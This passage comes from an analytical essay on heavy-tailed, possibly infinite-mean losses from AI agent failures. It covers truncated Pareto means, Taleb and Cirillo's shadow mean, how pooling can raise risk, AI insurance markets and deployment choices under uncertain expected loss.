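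The frequency forecast is still useful. If a developer halves the rate of failures without changing their severity, losses above any given size become half as frequent, whatever the tail index and even if the mean loss is infinite.

The calculation also assumes that failures are equally costly wherever they occur. If 19 of the 20 expected failures happen in test copies of systems, where mistakes cost little, losses above $10 million might come once in 330 years instead of once in 16. If the failures cluster in payment tasks, such losses could come much more often. A company can allow for this by forecasting failures separately for tasks with different permissions and using a separate severity tail for each.

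## Estimating losses when the mean is infinite or unstable

A company can calculate its expected total loss by multiplying the expected number of failures by the average loss per failure only if that average is finite and can be estimated.

The fitted model may have an infinite mean, as a Pareto distribution with α = 0.74 does, so that the sample average never settles.

Even a finite mean may be too hard to estimate from any realistic sample. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, fitted a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, to the death tolls of 72 historical epidemics. Under this fit, epidemics that kill at least a million people kill 109 million on average. The 18 such epidemics in the data killed an average of 21 million, so if the fit is right, an estimate from 2,400 years of history would be about five times too low.

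Finally, the mean may be finite only because losses have a maximum. If losses follow a power law with α below 1 up to that maximum, an analyst can calculate a mean, but it depends mostly on the maximum. If agent losses turn out to have an α below 1, this is the realistic case, because nobody can lose an infinite sum.

### Infinite-mean models in a finite world

The case against infinite-mean models is that real losses are bounded. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) notes that a company can't lose more than its capitalization and a war can't kill more people than are alive. In *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo therefore describes war as "only apparently" an infinite-mean phenomenon, whose true mean is finite but hard to estimate.

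Chen and Wang agree that the financial world is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better. They also cite Mandelbrot's point that a finite sample mean proves little, and warn that adding a bound can give varying or even misleading results.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose losses follow the Pareto distribution in the first section's table, but no loss can exceed $100 billion. Only about one loss in 300,000 would reach that limit, so the average loss of a company with a few thousand losses would climb just as it would without a limit. *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (2025) makes a similar point about portfolios, that some conclusions about infinite-mean losses still hold across a wide range of loss sizes if the limit is high enough.

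An infinite-mean model can describe the recorded losses well and still be unsuitable for calculating an average, because the average depends on losses far larger than any in the record.

The tail index α determines how much a bound on losses matters, so it is worth checking first. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical fire insurer that faces claims of about $5 million once a year and $25 million once a decade, and concludes that its expected loss is infinite. A commenter replied that even if every insured building burned down, the bill might be $10 billion, so the mean must be finite. But if claims five times larger are about 11 times rarer, α is about 1.5 and the mean is finite even without a limit. With a minimum claim of $1 million, claims above $10 billion would contribute only 1% of the mean. The post's conclusion would follow if 1.5 were the exponent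 of the density, which would make α 0.5. The $10 billion limit would then make the mean finite, but at about $100 million a month, or 40 times the insurer's revenue.

### How the maximum determines the mean

Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with minimum L, and losses above H never happen. The density keeps its shape between L and H, but it has to be scaled up so that the probabilities still add to 1:

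f(x) = αL^α x^(−α−1) / (1 − (L/H)^α).

Multiplying by x and integrating from L to H gives the mean:

m(H) = (αL/(1 − α)) · ((H/L)^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − (L/H)^α).

When α is exactly 1, the mean is L·ln(H/L)/(1 − L/H). The table shows the results for a minimum loss of 1.

| Tail index α | H = 1,000 | H = 1 million | H = 1 billion | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 11 |
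| 1 | 6.9 | 14 | 21 | Infinite |
| 0.74 | 14 | 100 | 620 | Infinite |

When α is 1.5, the maximum can be wrong by a factor of a million and hardly change the mean. But at α = 0.74, raising the maximum from 1,000 to 1 million multiplies the mean by seven, even though the recorded losses stay the same. Analysts often choose the maximum casually, perhaps using a round number or the company's market value, and when α is below 1, that choice largely determines the estimate. Even at α = 1.1, where the mean is finite without a maximum, setting the maximum at 1 million lowers the mean by a quarter.

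The mean also depends on what happens at the maximum. The formula assumes that losses above H are impossible, but a failure that would cost more than a company is worth may simply cost it everything. In 2012 someone at the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally connected a program that generated random test orders to the real stock market. The error lasted about 45 minutes and, as the discussion under *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* recounts, it finished the company. To model such losses, the analyst should count every loss above H as exactly H. The mean is then the area under the exceedance curve up to H:

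E[min(X, H)] = ∫₀^H P(X > x) dx.

For α = 0.74 and a minimum of 1, this gives about 20 when H is 1,000 and 137 when H is 1 million, compared with 14 and 100 in the table. Society's maximum loss can also be higher than the company's, since customers and creditors may bear what the company can't pay.

An analyst can estimate the maximum loss from data only if some recorded losses have come close to it. The method that Albrecher and Beirlant used to estimate a maximum for German flood losses relies on a visible bend among the largest observations, and without one it can return an infinite maximum. They also note that insurers may inspect the largest claims more closely, which could make the tail thinner than one would expect from the medium-sized claims. An analyst can model this by multiplying the power law by exp(−(βx)^τ), so that the tail fades gradually. But β and τ are as hard to estimate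 as the maximum if no recorded loss has reached the range where the fading begins.

### The shadow mean

Taleb and Cirillo propose a way to use extreme value theory when losses have a known but very distant maximum. They first convert each loss Y, which lies between L and H, to a new value Z with no upper limit:

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

The transformation barely changes losses far below the maximum, H. If H is the world's population, the Black Death's toll of about 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million. As losses approach H, their transformed values grow without limit, so a loss of 99% of H becomes about 4.6H.

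The analyst then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the values of Z above a threshold u. If the fit gives a tail index α and a scale σ, converting back to the original scale gives the mean of losses above u:

u + (H − u) · e^c · c^α · Γ(1 − α, c), where c = ασ/H.

Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which standard software can calculate. Taleb and Cirillo call the result the shadow mean because it isn't directly visible in the data. It is finite even when α is below 1, and it is often larger than the sample mean because it includes possible losses between the largest recorded loss and H.

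*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applied the method to 565 conflicts since the year 1, with death tolls rescaled to the 2015 world population. The estimate of ξ was 1.59 (standard error 0.13), clearly above 1. For conflicts with more than 145,000 rescaled deaths, the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice the sample mean of 17.7 million. With thresholds from 50,000 to 1 million, the ratio of the shadow mean to the sample mean ranged from 2.9 to 1.85.

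*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applies the same method to epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people and reports a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. The evidence here is much weaker, because only 25 epidemics exceeded the threshold and the estimate of ξ was 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so a value below 1 is quite possible. The shadow mean also seems to be miscalculated. With the published parameters, the formula gives about 57 million for epidemics above the threshold. Extending the fitted curve to all 72 epidemics gives a figure near 20 million. Even 57 million is very uncertain. With the scale fixed, lowering ξ by one standard error gives about 14 million, and raising it by one standard error gives about 147 million.

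### Objections to the shadow mean

The main objection is that the conversion formula is arbitrary. In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) kept α at 0.62 and the world population at 8 billion, and changed only how the tail behaves near the maximum. Each row below gives the resulting mean for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths.

| Behaviour near the maximum | Mean deaths |
|---|---|
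| Gradual exponential cutoff at a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| Another conversion formula of the same general type | 3.9 million |
| Power law that stops abruptly at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's conversion | 26.5 million |
| Every larger value counted as exactly 8 billion | 29.9 million |

The lowest figures are hard to believe, since the Black Death alone adds more than 5 million to the average of the 25 largest epidemics. But the others differ a lot, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Cirillo and Taleb's conversion changes the largest recorded toll by less than 1%, so it has almost no effect on the estimate of α. It mainly affects the range between 138 million and 8 billion deaths, where there are no observations.

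Corral also found that the conversion makes near-total catastrophes surprisingly likely. With his values, about one in 700 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths would kill over 63% of the world's population. Taleb and Cirillo's method gives a higher mean than an abrupt cutoff, contrary to their expectation, because it moves the probability of impossibly large losses to values near the maximum.

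The epidemic data may not follow a power law. Corral estimated α at 0.34 above 33,000 deaths and 0.45 above about 360,000, and the estimate rose above 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal distribution would also produce estimates that rise with the threshold. Corral doesn't rule out a power law, which simple models of contagion can generate, but the record is too incomplete to establish one.

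Researchers dispute whether one distribution fits the whole record of wars. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found evidence of changes in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950, and in 1994. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend, and argued that a few quiet decades are weak evidence of a decline when conflicts with at least 5 million deaths are on average 93 years apart. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) estimates that it would take nearly 100 more years of data to tell whether the relative peace since the Second World War is more than luck.

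The death tolls are also uncertain. Fagan and colleagues cite common estimates of 20 to 30 million deaths in China's Taiping rebellion and one estimate of 70 million, while a standard dataset records about 111,000 battle deaths for the rebellion's second phase. Cirillo and Taleb tested their results by altering death tolls and removing events, and ξ almost always stayed above 1. These checks are good evidence that a few bad records don't explain the fat tail, but they don't test the assumed behaviour near the maximum.

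For wars, the maximum is fairly clear, and raising it from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only from 36.9 million to 40.4 million. The maximum loss from an AI agent could be anything from the value of one small company to the combined losses of every customer of a large model provider. With the same α as for wars, a thousandfold difference in the maximum would change the mean about 13-fold.

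The shadow mean is therefore a useful warning that the sample mean may be too low, but it is a poor basis for a budget. Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, considers it pointless to calculate such means and recommends other measures of risk. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which accepts Cirillo and Taleb's analysis of epidemics, also advises forecasting "things other than the mean", so the two sides disagree less about this advice than about the statistics.

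### What an analyst can still report

Exceedance probabilities, quantiles and return levels are finite for any tail index. They also don't depend on the maximum, as long as it is higher than the loss sizes in question. An analyst with 1,000 losses can estimate the 99% quantile directly, since about ten losses will exceed it. Quantiles beyond the data depend on the fitted tail, so they need intervals, which may be very wide.

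The analyst can also report the mean for several possible maximum losses instead of choosing one. The table does this for the Pareto distribution from the first section, with α = 0.74 and a median loss of $10,000. Any loss above the maximum counts as equal to the maximum.

| Maximum loss | 99% VaR | Mean loss | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million | $105,000 | $6 million |
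| $1 billion | $2 million | $373,000 | $33 million |
| $100 billion | $2 million | $1.3 million | $121 million |
| None | $2 million | Infinite | Infinite |

A reader who disagrees with the analyst's maximum can use a different row. Raising the maximum, H, by one dollar adds P(X > H) dollars to the mean, so the exceedance curve also shows the effect of each further increase.

VaR is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond $2 million. Expected shortfall does, because it averages VaR over all higher levels. For a Pareto distribution, VaR at level p is L(1 − p)^(−1/α), which grows so fast as p approaches 100% that its average is infinite when α is 1 or less. Setting a maximum loss makes expected shortfall finite, but expected shortfall then depends on that maximum even more than the mean does.

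*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) explains that convex risk measures, a family that includes expected shortfall and never penalises diversification, aren't useful for losses without a finite mean. It suggests using VaR or Range VaR instead. Range VaR averages VaR between two levels and leaves out the most extreme losses. For the table's distribution with no maximum, Range VaR is about $8 million between 99% and 99.9%, and $23 million between 99% and 99.99%. Both are finite, but the choice of upper level is arbitrary, much as the choice of maximum was.

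VaR avoids that choice, but two agents can have the same 99% VaR and very different tails. If both agents' losses follow Pareto distributions with a 99% VaR of $2 million, the loss exceeded once in 10,000 cases is about $43 million when α is 1.5 and $1 billion when α is 0.74. Analysts should therefore report VaR at several levels, including some beyond the range of the data, with uncertainty intervals.

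Infinite values also cannot be used to rank options. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) points out that someone who considers every option infinitely risky has no reason to prefer one to another. Exceedance probabilities can still rank some of them. If one agent is less likely than another to exceed each possible loss size, it is safer even if both have an infinite mean loss.

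## Pooling and insuring losses with very heavy tails

A company that can't estimate its own worst loss would normally buy insurance. The insurer doesn't need to know which customers will suffer a loss, because the average loss across many policies is usually much steadier than the loss on any one of them. But when the tail index α is 1 or less, pooling independent losses makes a very large average loss per policy more likely.

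### How pooling normally lowers risk

Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, and their losses are independent. An insurer covering only one of them would need $1 million in reserve to be sure of paying. If it covered all 100, total claims would exceed $5 million less than once in 1,000 years on average, so a reserve of $50,000 per policy would nearly always be enough.

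Pooling has two opposite effects here. The chance of at least one claim rises from 1% to 63%, but each claim costs only $10,000 per policy. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) shows that the first effect is general, because spreading a risk always raises the chance of exceeding a small enough loss. For ordinary losses, the second effect outweighs the first further out in the tail. If the variance is finite, the standard deviation of the average loss falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of policies.

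Pooling has some benefit if losses have a finite mean. Vincent compares a pool with an insurer that covers the whole loss of one customer chosen at random. Both have the same expected loss, but the pool's loss varies less.

### Why it can raise risk

The average of n losses exceeds x whenever one of them exceeds nx. Any of the n losses could be that large, but under a power law a loss above nx is n^α times less likely than a loss above x. For very large x, the average is therefore about n^(1 − α) times as likely to exceed x as a single loss is. With 100 policies, that factor is one-tenth when α is 1.5 and about 3.3 when α is 0.74. In the second case, having 100 chances of a very large loss outweighs the benefit of dividing that loss by 100.

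Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that this reversal isn't confined to the far tail. If X₁, …, Xₙ are independent losses from the same Pareto distribution as X, with α of 1 or less, then

P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) ≥ P(X > x) for every x.

The weights θ are the insurer's shares of each loss, and they add up to 1. The left side describes a diversified portfolio and the right side a concentrated one. The diversified portfolio's loss is strictly more likely to exceed any given level above the minimum, provided the insurer has a share in at least two of the losses.

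The case α = 1 can be worked out directly for two equal shares. With a minimum loss of 1,

P((X₁ + X₂)/2 > x) = 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²).

A single loss exceeds x with probability 1/x, so the last term is the amount that pooling adds to this probability. At x = 10, the probability is 11.5% for the average of the pair and 10% for the single loss. Chen and colleagues extend the result to a smaller α by raising these losses to the power 1/α, which gives Pareto losses with index α. Raising the losses to this power and then averaging them gives a result at least as large as averaging them first, so pooling still increases the probability of a large loss.

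The same inequality can't hold for finite-mean losses, except in the trivial case where the losses always equal one another. If a pooled portfolio were more likely than a single risk to exceed every level, its mean would be higher, but sharing identically distributed risks leaves the mean unchanged. The result covers rare catastrophes, where most policies have no loss in most years, whether the losses come from one triggering event or several.

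### What happens with 100 policies

Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, give a scaling rule for stable distributions, a family with power-law tails. For n equal policies, it implies that pooling multiplies VaR per policy by

n^(1/α − 1).

Pareto losses follow the same rule approximately at very high quantiles. With 100 policies, VaR per policy rises about fivefold when α is 0.74 and falls to about a fifth when α is 1.5. At the 99% level, VaR per policy for α = 1.5 falls only to about a third, because pooling can't remove the average loss.

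Even when losses have a finite mean, pooling may not help much. At α = 1.1, pooling 100 policies reduces the VaR per policy far in the tail by only about a third, and halving it takes roughly 2,000 policies.

The rule also shows why growth can hurt an insurer. If α is 0.74, doubling the number of policies doubles the premiums but multiplies the capital needed by about 2.6. Trout and colleagues warn in their blueprint for AI insurance that, with heavy enough tails, new policies add exposure to catastrophe faster than they add premium.

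Independence between losses doesn't help an insurer here, though it is normally the best protection. Pooling 100 independent losses with α = 0.74 raises VaR per policy fivefold, whereas pooling 100 losses that were always equal would leave it unchanged, because their average would equal each of them. Chen and Wang cite a result for one family of dependent losses in which stronger dependence makes the total smaller in the tail if the mean is infinite, and larger if it is finite. This doesn't give an insurer a reason to welcome customers who all use the same model, because the insurer would still owe 100 claims at once, and the comparison assumes that a shared fault doesn't make each claim larger.

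### What policy limits change

Real policies have limits, which make the insurer's mean loss finite. Ibragimov and Walden proved that pooling can still raise the chance of exceeding a given loss if the limit is high enough. The limit their proof requires rises with the number of policies, so a risk with a given limit behaves like an infinite-mean risk in a small pool but like an ordinary risk in a large one.

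The table shows the approximate 99% VaR per policy when each policy has one loss drawn from the first section's Pareto distribution, with α = 0.74 and a median of $10,000.

| Limit per policy | 1 policy | 10 policies | 100 policies | 1,000 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million | $1 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
| $1 billion | $2 million | $4.5 million | $10 million | $1.8 million |
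| None | $2 million | $4.5 million | $10 million | $23 million |

With a $10 million limit, pooling becomes worthwhile at around five policies. With a $1 billion limit, VaR per policy rises fivefold before it falls, and the insurer needs roughly 800 policies to bring it back to its starting level.

A low limit makes the pool safe by leaving the largest losses with the customer. If the customer's loss can't exceed $1 billion, insuring the first $10 million covers only about 28% of its expected loss, and this is the part it was most able to bear itself.

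### The non-diversification trap

The rise and fall in the middle row can prevent a market from forming. Suppose eight insurers could each sell 100 policies with a $1 billion limit. None would want to start alone, because each would need about five times as much capital per policy as it would for a single policy. If all eight shared their risks through reinsurance, they would have about 800 policies and roughly break even. A few more insurers would make the arrangement worthwhile, but each insurer gains only if the others join.

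*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) models how insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or take part in reinsurance even when the market as a whole has enough capacity to share the risk fully. In the model, these nondiversification traps can arise when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability, meaning that owners can't lose more than they invested.

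The case against pooling depends on what the insurer is trying to avoid, and limited liability changes that. If losses are bounded and a risk-averse owner must pay all of them, diversification is always preferable under standard expected utility theory, as Ibragimov and Walden acknowledge. An owner with limited liability cares whether the company fails, but not how far its debts exceed its capital. Holding small shares in many enormous risks can make failure more likely, so such an owner may prefer to take one whole risk or none.

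Reinsurance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chen and Wang describe a market in which insurers trade independent infinite-mean risks to reduce their own risk measures. At equilibrium, they may swap entire risks but do not split them. If the mean is finite and the insurers use expected shortfall, they share the risks in proportion to what each held at the start.

Evidence that cyber insurance is in such a trap is weak. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) simulated insurers whose losses were capped and found that the benefit of pooling first fell and then rose when α was between 0.8 and 1.12. It also fitted a distribution to 9,015 data breaches and got an α of 0.19, at which pooling kept making the insurer worse off and the simulated market failed completely. That estimate is far below most other cyber estimates and hard to take literally.

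Much of insurers' reluctance to cover cyber or AI risks may come from a lack of information. Insurers know little about their customers' controls, and the customers most eager to buy may be those with the worst controls. This problem and the trap would both lead to low limits and missing cover, so the absence of a market doesn't show that α is below 1.

### AI cover in 2026

Most cover for agents is still "silent" cover under older policies. Trout and colleagues report that many insurers have responded to rising AI losses and lawsuits by excluding AI from those policies, while cyber insurers are rewriting theirs. Some insurers sell explicit AI cover, either added to an existing policy or as a separate one, but Trout and colleagues describe it as early and inconsistent.

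They call exclusions prudent because the old premiums didn't account for agents. An agent can receive open-ended instructions, and a developer can change every copy of it at once, which no one can do with a company's employees. But an exclusion only shifts the loss to the customer. In surveys they cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed AI adoption because they feared errors, and more than 90% wanted insurance designed for generative AI.

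Over two-thirds of those leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for such cover. That shows interest, but not that a market would work at the price insurers need to charge. If pooling multiplies the capital needed per policy by five, a 10% increase in premium will cover little of the added cost.

To limit accumulation events, Trout and colleagues suggest that policies exclude losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider. The remaining claims would be closer to independent and, if α is above 1, easier to pool. However, customers would bear losses they can do little to prevent. The insurer would also have to show that the model caused the failure, not the customer's own software or permissions, and Trout and colleagues concede that the exclusion can't be enforced without suitable logs.

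Their main target, which is more ambitious, is for one large company to be able to combine policies with total limits in the billions of dollars by 2030. They believe this is possible if insurers share incident data, agree on standards and monitor customers' agents. The table suggests that if losses within those limits have an index near 0.74, an insurer would also need a very large pool before high limits became cheaper to offer. Better controls could reduce the number of policies required, but only if they made large losses rarer relative to small ones.

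Some of the authors have a financial interest in this outcome. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose business is AI insurance, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the broker Aon. The lead author's company also estimates that US output could be about $200 billion lower after ten years if insurers fail to support AI adoption. It got that figure by changing a country's score in an International Monetary Fund model by an amount it chose itself, so the estimate is a guess about how much insurance matters and shouldn't carry much weight in an argument for public support.

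### Who would pay for catastrophes

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion, such as those caused by a failure at a major supplier, and virtually none above that. Their examples of larger events are AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of human control over an AI system. For comparison, they put US losses at about $150 billion for the September 11 attacks and $20 trillion for the COVID-19 pandemic, in 2026 dollars.

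The $50 billion line is a judgement, not a fitted model's output. In their study of cyber accumulation events, Henderson and colleagues thought the global insurance market could manage a loss of $200 billion. The two estimates may differ partly because a cyber outage is more familiar than a bioterrorist attack. Even past losses are disputed. Trout and colleagues put US losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage in the tens of billions of dollars, whereas Henderson and colleagues used $1.7 billion.

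If AI catastrophes had the same tail index as those cyber events, catastrophes above $50 billion would account for about three-quarters of the expected cost of events between $2 billion and $2 trillion. Private insurers that covered every smaller event would still leave most of the expected cost uninsured, although they might pay the first part of a larger loss.

Trout and colleagues suggest several ways to cover the rest. One is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for frontier model developers. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US reactor operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share incident data. Their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, rewarded good performance with lower premiums. Serious incidents then declined sharply, and nuclear insurers came to pass less of the risk to reinsurers.

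The inspections are a more useful precedent for AI developers than the pooling. If three developers formed a mutual and their losses were independent with an α of 0.74, sharing losses equally would raise each member's VaR by almost half. The mutual's value would have to come from giving each developer a reason and a right to check the others' safety. Inspections may be harder among AI companies, because an inspector could learn commercial secrets and models change much faster than reactors do.

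Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors from outside the insurance industry. Investors lend a fixed sum, receive interest, and lose some or all of the sum if a specified event occurs. Because they can't lose more than they lent, they can price the bond from the chance of the event and the share of the loan it would wipe out, even if the underlying loss has an infinite mean. They would still need a credible estimate of that chance. The contract would also need a trigger that both sides could verify, and an earthquake's magnitude is easier to verify than AI's disputed role in a disaster.

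The proposals rely on the state to cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues point to the market for terrorism insurance, which collapsed after the September 11 attacks. Construction projects stopped and airlines grounded flights until the government intervened. A state can borrow and tax after a disaster, so, unlike an insurer, it doesn't need to hold the full amount in advance. But an advance agreement could specify who qualifies for help and what they pay for it, which would be difficult to settle fairly during an emergency.

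The non-diversification trap is an argument for a smaller public role. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency could coordinate insurers to share the risk. If the problem is that no insurer wants to join first, the agency might solve it without paying any claims. Coordination would not be enough if the largest possible loss were so high that even a pool of the whole market would be too small.

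The nuclear industry also offers a precedent for special liability rules. Electric utilities refused to invest in reactors until insurance limited their potential losses. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has since amended, requires US reactor operators to carry private insurance, makes them share the cost of a larger accident, and limits their total liability. A similar law for AI could guarantee victims a source of payment even if the developer went bankrupt. It could also hold every developer partly responsible for the others' accidents, which would give them a reason to support inspections.

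The main objection to a liability cap or a state backstop is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A developer that pays only the first $10 billion of a disaster has no financial reason to keep the loss from growing to $100 billion. Charging for the backstop would help if the price rose with each developer's risk, but the state would have the same shortage of data on extreme losses as private insurers. If it set the price too low, taxpayers would subsidise the riskiest systems.

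Moral hazard would remain even without a backstop, because a developer can't pay more than it owns and may expect a rescue anyway. Safety conditions would therefore matter more than the exact premium. A state could require outside testing, limits on what agents can access and a plan for shutting them down quickly, and withdraw cover from a developer that failed to comply. Enforcing these conditions before a disaster would be easier than recovering the money afterwards.

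## Making deployment decisions without a reliable expected loss

The standard rule is to deploy an agent if its expected benefit exceeds its expected loss. Each expectation is the sum of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the rule's appeal with a doctor choosing among three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. One will partly cure it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the partial cure. A rule that considered only which drug might turn out best would reject it, because one of the others is certain to be better.

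A common defence of maximising expected value is that someone who always does so will almost certainly do better over enough independent choices. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, replies that this argument needs an infinitely long run, which nobody faces. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer the rule if they considered their whole series of decisions together. Both defences are weaker for fat-tailed losses. If the mean is infinite, the average loss grows as the series gets longer instead of becoming steadier, and one huge loss can end the series early.

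Critics of expected-loss reasoning argue that nobody can estimate the mean loss, that the mean may not exist, and that it is the wrong target when a single loss can make recovery impossible.

### A choice between two agents

Suppose a company worth $500 million can deploy agent A, agent B or neither. Each year, either agent would save the company $6 million and fail about 20 times.

Agent A's losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $5,000 and a tail index α of 0.8. Half of its failures cost less than $12,000, and the average loss across 100 failures would typically be about $75,000. Agent B's losses are spread evenly between $100,000 and a hard cap of $300,000, so they average $200,000. Based on observed averages, A costs $1.5 million a year and B costs $4 million.

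But A's true mean is infinite unless its losses have a maximum. The table counts any larger loss as equal to the maximum.

| Largest possible loss from A | A's expected loss per year | Choice under the standard rule |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2.8 million | A |
| $500 million | $4.6 million | B |
| $5 billion | $7.5 million | B, and A is worse than deploying nothing |

The middle row describes the company's own position, because it can't lose more than it is worth. The bottom row could describe society's position, if customers and creditors bear any losses beyond that. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers have too little reason to prevent harms that fall on society at large. Here the company and the public could agree on every fact about A and still disagree about whether to allow it.

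### When nobody can estimate the mean

The case for B in the middle row depends on a fairly precise estimate of A's tail index, α. With 100 recorded failures, the 95% interval for α would run from about 0.64 to 0.96. If α were 0.9, A would cost the company about $2.3 million a year, and B would cost more than A for any maximum below about $40 billion.

More data would narrow that interval, but the economist Martin Weitzman identified a case in which no finite amount of data is enough. His "dismal theorem," from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), concerns a society's future consumption, C, measured relative to today's. People value extra consumption more when they have less, so the model sets marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, to C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If Y is the natural logarithm of C, this equals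 e^(−ηY).

If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, expected marginal utility is finite:

E[e^(−ηY)] = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

In practice, people have to estimate s from n observations and some prior knowledge. Averaging over the values of s that remain possible turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, whose density falls only as a power of the distance from the centre. The exponent is n + k, where k measures the strength of the prior knowledge. As Y falls, marginal utility grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power-law decline in probability, so expected marginal utility is infinite however large n is.

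To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If η is 2 and that value is 100 times annual consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if the value is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. By the theorem, expected marginal utility grows without limit as the value rises. The finite answer therefore depends on the floor, much as a truncated mean depends on the chosen maximum.

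In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus, also an economist, replied that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. One is that utility must fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that this condition is strange, because real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when prevention is ruinously expensive. A society that met the condition would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000.

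The other condition is on the tail, where the theorem assumes a power law for the logarithm of consumption. This makes the tail heavier than any power law on consumption itself would. Nordhaus works out a milder case, in which the reciprocal of consumption follows a Pareto distribution and expected marginal utility is infinite only if risk aversion is high enough relative to the tail index. He estimates a tail index of about 4.2 from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concludes that even an index of 3 would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which is more than people normally show.

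That conclusion seems too reassuring. His condition uses the exponent of a density, which here is one less than the tail index, so an index of 3 requires a risk aversion of only 3. He also estimates a lower index, around 2.3, for the very worst disasters. A risk aversion of 2.3 would then be enough, and Weitzman considers 2 plausible. However, these lower estimates rest on few cases, and they don't show that the mean diverges.

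Nordhaus argues that an infinite expected loss need not make a choice unclear. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes would add the same loss to every policy and would not affect which policy is best. He suggests repeating an analysis with rarer and rarer events to see whether the decision keeps changing. The choice between the two agents eventually stops changing. If α is 0.8, A's expected loss keeps growing as the assumed maximum loss rises, but B is the better choice for every maximum above about $264 million.

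Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was much more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the technicalities. The basic idea survives the criticism, because even though the theorem doesn't prove that the tail always matters, an analyst who leaves it out should have to show that it can be ignored.

### When the mean is infinite

The St. Petersburg game is the classic case of an infinite mean. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and receives $2 if that takes one toss, $4 for two, $8 for three, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, yet Chen and Wang note that few people would pay more than $20 to play.

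One reply is that nobody could pay the largest prizes. If the bank can pay no more than about $1.1 trillion (2^40 dollars), the game's expected payoff is $41, and doubling the bank's wealth adds only $1. This reply works well because the payoffs have a tail index of 1. With an index of 0.8, as for agent A, each tenfold increase in the maximum loss eventually multiplies the mean loss by about 1.6.

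In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed another answer, valuing the logarithm of the prize rather than the prize itself. A player with no other wealth would then value the game at $4. But if the prizes grow fast enough, the expected logarithm is infinite too. Bernoulli's approach also helps only with gains. Someone who cares less about each extra dollar won usually cares more about each extra dollar lost, so risk aversion makes a fat-tailed loss look worse.

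Benefits can be fat-tailed as well. Chen and Wang cite estimates that the financial returns from some technological innovations have a tail index below 1. If both the benefit and the loss have infinite means, their expected difference is undefined. Tarsney discusses a similar case, the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n dollars if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. The expected payoff can come out as any number, depending on the order in which its terms are added.

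An agent's gains may also be fat-tailed, which weakens any argument that counts only the tail of losses. A company that refuses every agent with a fat-tailed loss might give up a rare, enormous gain, such as a major drug discovery. But many agents can't produce such a gain. An agent that approves payments can save at most the cost of the clerks it replaces, but it could lose everything in the accounts it controls. Even when a large gain is possible, it can't help a company that has already gone bankrupt.

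### When one loss can end the game

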